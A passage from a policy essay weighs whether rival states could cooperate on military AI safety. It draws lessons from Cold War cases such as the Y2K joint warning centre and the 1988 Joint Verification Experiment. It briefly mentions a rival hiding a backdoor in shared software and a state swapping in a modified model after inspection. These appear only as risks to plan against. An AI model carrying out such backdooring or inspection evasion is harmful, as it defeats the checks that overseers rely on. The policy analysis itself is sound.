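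Russia and China have compared their doctrines on military AI, but most of what is known about their joint military work concerns other technology. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. The two governments have revealed little about it, so outsiders don't know whether it uses machine learning. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese companies that it accused of making long-range attack drones with Russian arms firms. China denies supplying weapons for the war in Ukraine. Around the start of 2025 Putin told his government and Russia's largest bank to do more AI research with China, but this doesn't show that the two countries have a working system.

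China and Pakistan jointly developed the JF-17 fighter aircraft, which first flew in 2003. After the fighting of May 2025, an Indian general said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments, and Pakistan's army chief rejected claims of outside support. Such intelligence sharing, even if it happened, would not be joint AI development. There is little public evidence that the two countries have developed AI together, though they would have good reason to hide it.

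### How joint weapons look to other states

Military cooperation can frighten the states that are left out. In July 2025 the AUKUS countries used jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the algorithms analyse data from listening buoys and help crews find "adversary submarines" faster than human operators could alone. China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on submarines, and its planners will probably assume that China is the adversary.

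Pakistan has a similar complaint about the BrahMos, a missile that India and Russia, two friendly states, developed together. India accidentally launched one in 2022, and others hit the air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025. The jointly developed missile thus made Pakistan's nuclear decisions harder.

Partners in joint development share the cost, may finish sooner and can put the result on more aircraft. Supporters of joint work can reply, and are partly right, that India would have acquired a fast cruise missile anyway and that the United States could have written sonar software by itself. How much the product alarms other states depends mainly on what it does. Software that finds submarines threatens another state's ability to retaliate, whereas the X-ray machine at Valduc helps to maintain existing warheads.

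Another objection to the proposal is that if the United States and China built military AI together, India and Russia would want to know what it was for. Inviting them to join might reassure them, but each new member would bring more secrets to protect and more disputes that could end the project.

### Soviet help for China's bomb

Soviet nuclear aid to China, which began in 1957, was the most generous sharing of nuclear weapons technology between two states that later became enemies. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues from Chinese and Russian archives that Nikita Khrushchev agreed to it for political reasons. In June 1957 he defeated other Soviet leaders' attempt to remove him, and Mao Zedong promptly supported him. That October the Soviet Union promised China a model atomic bomb with blueprints, uranium enrichment equipment, sample missiles and help designing a test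 site. According to Russian sources, 640 Soviet specialists worked in the Chinese nuclear programme, though a former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000.

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study.

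In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told Beijing that it would not send the model bomb for the time being. Its stated reason, in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), was that Western countries might wreck the talks on a nuclear test ban if they learned of the transfer. This was a convenient excuse, but the fear was reasonable, since the United States and Britain would have been alarmed. The letter offered continued help with China's nuclear industry, but the last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960.

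Their departure delayed many projects but did not stop the programme, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. When the two countries fought on their border in 1969, the Soviet Union faced a nuclear arsenal it had helped create. In Kydd's model, a state needs more trust before it gives help that could later be used against it. Years of joint work had not built enough trust for the cooperation to survive a shelling campaign and a dispute over a captured missile.

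### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research programme to develop a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev feared that such a system would let the United States strike first. At Geneva in 1985, Reagan offered to share the system, which did not yet exist, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

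Reagan repeated his offer to share missile defense technology at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev answered that he could not take it seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) records the last American proposal, under which both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years but continue the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories, and the two leaders parted without an agreement.

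Reagan may well have been sincere when he promised to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. But he gave up nothing by making the promise, and he would leave office long before the technology was ready, so a later president could have refused to share it. Sharing it would also have taught Soviet engineers how to defeat the American system. If both superpowers had built working defenses, the smaller British, French and Chinese arsenals would have lost much of their value. A promise to share a future AI system would have most of these weaknesses.

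### Satellites to prevent false alarms

After the Soviet Union dissolved, American and Russian engineers designed two research satellites to improve both countries' early warning. The programme, called RAMOS, was also meant to encourage cooperation between the two armed forces, according to Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS* (2014). The satellites would have viewed the same scene from two angles, producing stereo images that could help an early-warning system distinguish a missile from sunlight reflected off a cloud, which had once caused a Soviet false alarm.

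*Memories of Project RAMOS (Russian American Observation Satellites) 1991* (Stair, 2023) describes the project from its chief scientist's point of view. To protect secrets, he first proposed that each country build its own satellite to the same specifications and share only the data. In the later design, both satellites were Russian, with instruments from both countries.

Stair's team negotiated with two competing Russian organisations, one that made spy satellites and one that made early-warning satellites. At a meeting with both, officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that the Americans had broken Russian law and were under arrest. Anatoly Savin, who ran the early-warning organisation, told the officers that the highest level of the Russian government had approved RAMOS. The officers relented late that evening, and afterwards the Americans worked only with Savin's organisation.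 This account comes from what Stair calls his "subjective memories", so some details may be embellished.

FlightGlobal put the planned cost of RAMOS at $344 million. The engineers solved more of their problems than the governments did. Aviation Week's *RAMOS satellite launch delayed, DOD says* reported that the launch was delayed by a year because Congress cut the funding and the two governments were slow to negotiate a formal agreement. The team completed a joint review of the preliminary design, but the United States cancelled the programme in September 2004. The Pentagon had said it would find another project with Russia, but SpaceNews reported the following year that it had not. As with Apollo-Soyuz, the friendships outlasted the programme, and Stair's Russian colleagues sent him a birthday card more than six years after the cancellation.

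### Two centres for missile warnings

In January 1995 Russia's military briefly mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for an American missile. Accounts differ on how close Boris Yeltsin came to ordering a counterattack. In September 1998 he and Bill Clinton agreed to share information about missile launches, and their governments began planning a permanent joint centre in Moscow.

The matter became urgent as the year 2000 approached, because many older programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. A warning computer with this fault might falsely report an attack, though officials did not expect missiles to launch themselves. Russia abandoned the talks in March 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000), Russia returned late that summer after considerable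 American prodding, but no longer wanted American officers in Moscow. In September, the two defence ministers signed an agreement for a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado.

Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes how it worked. Three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators sat together on each shift, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. If American sensors detected a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres, the Russians could learn seven facts:

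- when it took off
- where it started
- its direction
- when it would land
- where it would land
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

Russia refused to contribute electronic data from its own sensors. The Russian officers saw only processed American signals, according to The Washington Times (1999). In the same article, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, dismissed the centre as "just a Band-Aid". He thought it distracted people from the decay of Russia's nuclear control.

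The crews watched Russian troops fire three short-range missiles into Chechnya and saw nothing else of note. The centre closed in mid-January, as planned. Because there was no false alarm, nobody knows whether the Russians would have believed the Americans during one. But the centre opened on time and worked as intended while the two governments were quarrelling over Kosovo and Chechnya.

In June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for the permanent centre, known as the Joint Data Exchange Center. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) committed each country to supply processed reports from its own warning system without naming the sensors. The two countries would share the costs equally and appoint two heads with equal rights. But they left taxes and customs duties for later, and agreed not to start construction until they had settled who would be liable for damage.

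The two governments never settled these questions. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction, while American officials feared setting a precedent for other countries. George W. Bush's administration was also more interested in missile defence. According to Steinbruner (2001), in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, the intended building in Moscow stood abandoned by June 2001, and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there. Governments that badly wanted the centre could have resolved a tax dispute, so the dispute probably reflected their weak commitment as much as it caused the project to fail.

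Even an open centre might not have prevented a war. Suppose a Russian commander receives a computer warning of an American attack and thinks it is equally likely to be real or false. The American officers say they see no launch. Suppose they would say this in 99% of false alarms, but also in 95% of real attacks, because their superiors would make sure of it. By Bayes' rule, their assurance raises the probability of a false alarm only from 50% to 51%. Geoffrey Forden of MIT similarly argued that Moscow would not rely on American information when relations were tense. He wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own warning system instead.

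The centre would have been more useful in a case like the Norwegian rocket launch. American officers could have reported a real launch and its direction, which the Russians could have checked on their own radar. Steinbruner thought sharing all sensor data as it arrived would reassure both sides much more, but the agreement did not require either side to state the margins of error in its reports.

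In the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a committee of American and Russian scientists concluded that sharing information for defence against shorter-range missiles could still benefit both countries. The committee also considered bolder measures, such as a jointly built radar, but judged that they would need much more trust than existed. That judgment is a problem for the proposal, which relies on joint work to produce that trust.

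### Why the temporary centre opened

The table compares the five attempts.

| Attempt | What the states would share | What it depended on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet aid to China, 1957–60** | Bomb technology, equipment and specialists | A lasting alliance | The Soviet Union withdrew |
| **Missile defence offer, 1985–86** | A system nobody had built | A promise that later presidents would have to keep | Gorbachev did not believe it |
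| **RAMOS, 1992–2004** | Instruments and data | Years of funding and a formal agreement | The United States cancelled it |
| **Permanent warning centre, agreed in 2000** | Processed launch reports from both sides | A building, and terms on tax and liability | It never opened |
| **Temporary warning centre, 1999–2000** | Seven facts per launch, from American sensors | A few weeks of work at an existing base | It worked as planned |

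The two centres are the most useful comparison, because the same two countries planned both at about the same time to stop a computer error from starting a war. Both also required little disclosure. These shared features probably helped, but they can't explain why only one centre opened.

The deadline probably explains why the United States and Russia opened their temporary Y2K centre but not the permanent one. The temporary centre would have been useless if it had opened in February 2000, so officials had to settle their differences or give up. They could argue about taxes on the permanent centre for years without any visible penalty. The temporary centre also had a fixed end date, which limited the risk to both sides. The Americans provided the room and the data, so the Russians had to give up very little. If the Americans had insisted on equal disclosure, they might have got no agreement.

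This is only one success, and it was more joint operation than joint development. The crews came closest to developing something together when they tested a prototype website where both countries could announce planned launches.

### A temporary watch for AI

Governments could choose a period to watch for AI errors together, even though they can't predict when errors will occur. Suppose the United States and China each plan a large exercise with autonomous ships and aircraft in the western Pacific during the same two weeks. Officers from both countries could sit in one room in Singapore throughout the exercises. If a ship or aircraft left its exercise area or lost contact with its operators, the country that owned it would report its type, position and course, and whether it was armed. Neither country would have to share an AI model or explain why it had failed.

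Such a watch would avoid one weakness of the warning centres, because the Chinese officers could check an American drone ship's reported position on their own radar instead of relying on an American assurance. They still couldn't tell whether a malfunction was real or faked. A report before they had noticed the ship, along with an offer to let them tow it away, would be better evidence of a real malfunction than an explanation afterwards.

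A joint watch over AI in nuclear early warning would be much harder to arrange than the one the United States and Russia held in Colorado for the Y2K bug. Since 1999, American law has restricted military contacts that would expose Chinese officers to sensitive nuclear or surveillance operations. China would also be unlikely to let American officers see how its warning system performs. Russia contributed no sensor data to the Colorado watch, even though the danger was a known fault on a known date.

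The risk of an AI accident would continue after the two-week exercise watch ended. But the two countries could repeat the watch at the next exercise. If a dispute over Taiwan or computer chips stopped it for a year, there would be no empty building for them to argue about.

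## Which AI projects rivals could share, and at what risk

Engineers who build something together have to disclose more than officers who watch an exercise together. The proposal's fifth premise is that the states gain more from joint work than they leak or lose. Both states are safer if a joint project prevents an accident that could have started a war, but if one state lets a secret slip, its rival gains what it loses. Joint work is therefore most likely to benefit both when they face the same danger and neither has much that the other could steal.

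### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort possible projects by what could go wrong. They consider research on making AI safe, not military AI in general, and describe four risks for a state that works with a rival:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, as training on human feedback can.
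- It may help the rival more than the state itself, which mainly worries whichever state is ahead.
- It may expose secrets outside AI. Two countries that study how well a model could attack power grids, for example, may have to explain how their own grids work.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They consider these risks in four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

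| Area | Risk ratings | Main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal for both capability risks; minimal to moderate for secrets and harm | It confirms claims about a system without improving it, but some methods require knowledge of a rival's hardware | Well suited to cooperation |
| **Protocols** | Minimal for all four | They write down what both sides already know | Well suited to cooperation |
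| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate for both capability risks; moderate for secrets and harm | Tools and computers for safety research also serve other purposes | More difficult |
| **Evaluations** | Moderate for secrets; minimal to moderate for the rest | Tests for dangerous abilities need specialist knowledge and ways of drawing out a model's full performance | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list of risks or areas is complete, and they do not think states should avoid the two harder areas. They leave the benefits of cooperation to future research, so their ratings can show which projects would carry little risk but not whether those projects would achieve anything, which the fifth premise also requires.

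The risk varies a lot within each area. Sharing a test of how often a model states falsehoods reveals much less than sharing a test of how well it breaks into computers. Sharing general software for running tests reveals little, but a rival could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model. Some joint research would add little to what rivals already learn from each other, because Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017.

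All 22 authors are affiliated with European or North American institutions, and a Chinese panel might have rated verification as riskier. Many proposals for verifying limits on AI depend on finding and monitoring the chips used to train it. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would also learn how well American export controls were working.

Rivals can reveal much more sensitive information by using a verification tool than by helping to develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how extensive inspections might have to be. The institute considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic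 operations and supervises those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips together outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues offer this as an answer to low trust but acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

American and Soviet weapons scientists once tested verification tools together on real nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

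The accusations depended on how American experts estimated the size of an explosion thousands of kilometres away. As van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), seismologists measured the magnitude of the waves and converted it into a yield with a formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past explosions of known yield, most of them in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. The bias correction allows for this difference, which can be large. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

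In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields needed a downward correction. They chose one about half as large as the data suggested to avoid underestimating the yields, so tests near the treaty limit could look like violations.

Random error also remained. Officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test therefore had only about one chance in 40 of reading 150 or less, and the same chance of reading 600 or more. Yet the Pentagon told Congress that the factor of two meant the Soviet Union could get away with a test of 300 kilotons or more, at least occasionally. Van der Vink and Paine add that seismologists could have reduced the factor to about 1.5 by combining three independent kinds of measurement.

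Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. American officials said this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But an error of one metre in measuring the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, and the method could not detect a secret test, because somebody has to dig the hole beforehand. It also put foreign technicians near the bomb, and the Soviet government would accept the method only if it revealed nothing about the bomb's design.

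In late 1987 the two governments decided to try both methods on one explosion in each country, and they signed the agreement in Moscow the following May. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the 105 pages of arrangements. Each side brought its own instruments. Soviet technicians lived at the Nevada Test Site for months, in trailers behind an orange plastic fence that Americans could cross only by invitation. Signs near the Soviet cables warned that guards could use deadly force. In Kazakhstan, the Soviets let the Americans drill with their own rig.

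The precautions were reasonable. In July 1988, Soviet inspectors found soil and rock from their test site in crates of personal belongings that three members of the American team had packed. US officials called it a misunderstanding. The three did not return, but the experiment went ahead.

The American explosion took place on 17 August and the Soviet one in September. Siegfried Hecker, whose laboratory, Los Alamos, had supplied the American device, told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that he had worried about an embarrassing yield of 200 kilotons, and even more that the device would not explode at all. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the American cables measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, within the limit. American officials insisted that the true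 yield was below 150. The cable readings were still within their claimed accuracy, and one explosion could not show which method was better.

The data the two sides exchanged beforehand may have mattered more than the explosions. In June each gave the other the yields and geology of five past tests, and they also exchanged rock cores. Seismologists could use these to calibrate their formula. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded that year that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as the cable. The 1974 treaty had already provided for a smaller exchange of this kind after ratification. Washington said it could not verify the treaty, but ratifying it could have provided much of the information years earlier.

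In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new rules that allowed both methods and on-site inspections. The Senate's intelligence committee held three hearings on whether the United States could detect violations and keep inspectors from spying (Boren 1990). The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it came into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this outcome to the experiment's success.

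The experiment clearly helped, but it produced little new restraint. Both states said they had been observing the 150-kiloton limit since 1976. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. Bush told the Senate that he would not consider further limits until after a period of experience with the treaty, but he did not say how long that period would be.

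Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban used the dispute to delay it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban and had set up the rival seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban gave much the same account in 1988. He wrote that some people in the government liked CORRTEX because work on it took up time without helping to verify a complete ban.

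Joint research on AI verification looks safe and constructive, so a government that does not want limits can support it for years while saying that the tools are not ready. The partners could guard against this by deciding in advance how accurate a tool must be and what they will do once it is. The Americans and Soviets did something similar in 1988, when everyone knew which treaty depended on the result of their joint verification work.

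Some participants valued the contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. That contact may have contributed to his later interest in Thomas Neff's uranium plan, but Russia's need for money explains that interest at least as well.

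### Three projects compared

The following projects are illustrations, and the ratings are rough judgments based on Bucknall and colleagues' four risks.

| | Common form for reporting AI incidents | Joint test for false alarms in early warning | Joint evaluation for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes AI more capable everywhere** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| **Helps the rival more** | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
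| **Exposes secrets** | Minimal when blank, moderate when filled in | Moderate | High |
| **Gives a chance to do harm** | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| **Possible gain** | Fewer accidents that look like attacks | Fewer false warnings of nuclear attack | Fewer models that could help terrorists |
| **Safest way to do it** | Write it together | Build the test together, run it separately | Test separately, compare methods in outline |

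The United States and China have not publicly defined the incidents that their new channel is meant to cover. An incident form would make officials settle on a definition in advance. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition could also help countries compare their records.

The form could have two parts. In the first, due within an hour, the reporting state would say where the system is acting, whether it is armed, whether its owner can still stop it, and whom to call. The second would explain the cause. The state could send that part later or never, because the cause is sensitive and an officer who sees an unknown drone approaching does not need it yet.

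The remaining risk is bad faith. A state could file a false report to cover an attack, though it could already tell the same lie by telephone. It could also press for definitions that exempt its own systems, as governments and companies have sometimes done when negotiating technical standards. The two sides would probably notice such exemptions if they each tried the draft form on a dozen invented incidents and compared their answers. A common form takes so few resources that it would be worthwhile if it prevented even one misunderstanding.

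**The false-alarm test.** A classifier is software that sorts data into categories, and one in an early-warning system might sort flashes of light into missile launches and everything else. Suppose it examines 1,000 harmless flashes a day and mistakes one in a million for a missile. It will then raise a false alarm about once every 2.7 years. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate p is no higher than this, engineers need a number of harmless examples, n, that the classifier sorts without a single mistake, where

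n ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of one in a million, n is about three million, and recording that many examples would take more than eight years. A simulator could generate them much faster. American and Chinese engineers could write the simulator together from published physics, covering sunlight on clouds, gas fires, research rockets and falling satellites. Each country would then run its own classifier on the examples at home, without having to hand over the classifier or any real sensor data.

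But a classifier that never reports a missile would pass this test perfectly. The engineers would have to add simulated attacks, which could expose secrets, because each side knows what its own missiles look like to a sensor and would rather not help the other recognise them. They could simulate a generic missile instead, but that would make the test less realistic. A state that learned which harmless events confused its rival's classifier could also try to disguise an attack as one of them, so both would want to keep their detailed scores private.

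A simulator also includes only the situations its designers thought of. Two frightening false alarms during the cold war came from a training tape and from sunlight at an unexpected angle, and testing software on three million variations of an ordinary cloud would not have prevented either. As with nuclear locks, passing the test could do harm if it made a government more willing to let software filter its warnings.

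The simulator would probably still be worth building. Each country would be safer if the other had fewer false alarms, and each could use the simulator without trusting the other's reported results. But without results they both trusted, neither country could tell whether the other's warning system was reliable.

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance by comparing how people perform on related tasks with and without the model. The United States and China have about as strong a common interest here as anywhere in AI, because neither wants terrorists to have such help and an epidemic would spread across borders.

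Joint testing would still be dangerous. To write good test questions, experts have to know which steps are hardest for an attacker, and a list of those steps would help an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a numerical score gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a target to optimize for. The testers would have to share the prompting methods that bring out a model's full ability, and some of those methods also make it better at other tasks. If they tested unreleased models together, each country's experts would also get access to the other's most valuable software.

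A state that suspected its rival of having a secret biological weapons programme would have particular reason to refuse. Even if the suspicion were wrong, nobody could quickly disprove it.

The two countries could instead get some of the benefit by coordinating. Each would test its own models with secret questions and tell the other what result would make it hold a model back. They could practise comparing methods on a harmless subject, such as whether models give accurate medical advice in English and Chinese. However, neither could check the other's results. Bucknall and colleagues list research on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, and on secure computing environments that keep test questions private. If these methods mature, a state might be able to prove that a particular model passed without showing anyone the questions. States would be sensible to develop the methods on harmless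 tests first.

### Where the nuclear comparison stops working

In 1988, scientists measured government-owned bombs in fixed shafts, using settled physics. AI systems are mostly owned by companies, can be copied and moved, and are tested with methods that change from year to year.

**Software is easy to copy.** Unlike a state that gives away a warhead, a state that gives away a model keeps the original, and the recipient can make a thousand more. Anyone can already download the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took slightly more computing power to train than their proposed limit allows. A state could also let inspectors test one version of a model and put a modified version into its command system that night.

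*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the work of Mauricio Baker, who argues that inspectors could concentrate on chips, which are physical objects. Others accept the comparison between chips and uranium but point out that chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive, and that controlling them does little once somebody has released a trained model. Baker's approach therefore suits limits on training new models better than limits on how armed forces use existing ones.

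**Companies own the leading systems.** Reagan could order Los Alamos to explode a bomb in front of Soviet scientists. An American president who wanted to show a leading AI model to Chinese engineers would need cooperation from a company with competitors, shareholders and customers in many countries. The company might refuse, or agree but withhold whatever it considered commercially valuable. But companies can also agree on some safety practices without waiting for a treaty, which Los Alamos could not have done.

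**The same AI model can have civilian and military uses.** Inspectors could distinguish permitted nuclear items from forbidden ones by measuring them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, which inspectors identified by the neutrons from its warheads. No instrument can show whether a language model will summarise medical records or choose targets, because the same model can do both. Civilian and military nuclear technology were never perfectly separable either. India, for example, used a research reactor for its 1974 nuclear test. But inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and no comparable measurement exists for a model.

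**AI methods improve faster than states negotiate.** The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to come into force, but a kilotonne meant the same at the end as at the beginning. A limit on the computation used to train AI would loosen over time, because better methods let developers train a more capable model each year with the same 10²⁴ operations. A limit that looks strict when diplomats propose it may be loose when they sign it. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition revise its thresholds, but each revision would give rivals another chance to disagree.

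Critics think these differences are too large for nuclear history to be much of a guide. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and collected the main objections to doing so. For example, Klyman and Piliero stress that AI is a general-purpose technology in which private organisations play a large part, and Stewart that it is digital and hard to detect. Many of the objections concern plans to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had trouble enforcing its rules even for materials that inspectors can weigh.

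Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, list several of the objections but still use nuclear arms control as their main model, because it dealt with dangers on a comparable scale and has the longest record of hostile great powers checking each other's promises. They do not think the old tools will work, and they conclude that AI researchers need to help invent new ones.

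Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on different grounds. Even where the two technologies differ, the comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies failed and why, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This defense answers people who would rule out the comparison altogether, but it does not support the claim that a particular arrangement will succeed with AI because it succeeded with nuclear weapons.

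The critics are right about most of the technical methods, since software has no equivalent of a cable in a borehole. Their objections are weaker against lessons about how governments behave, such as using a technical dispute to avoid a political decision, because the same kinds of governments are now negotiating about AI. The practical rules of 1988 also apply fairly well to AI: each side used its own instruments, the two exchanged specific data, and inspectors searched the luggage.

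Even the argument about speed is weaker than it appears. Once Reagan and Gorbachev wanted the experiment, their scientists could carry it out in about ten months because American engineers had already developed the cable method and seismologists had spent decades improving their own. Tools for checking AI are much less mature, so researchers who wait for a summit to start work on them will probably be too late.
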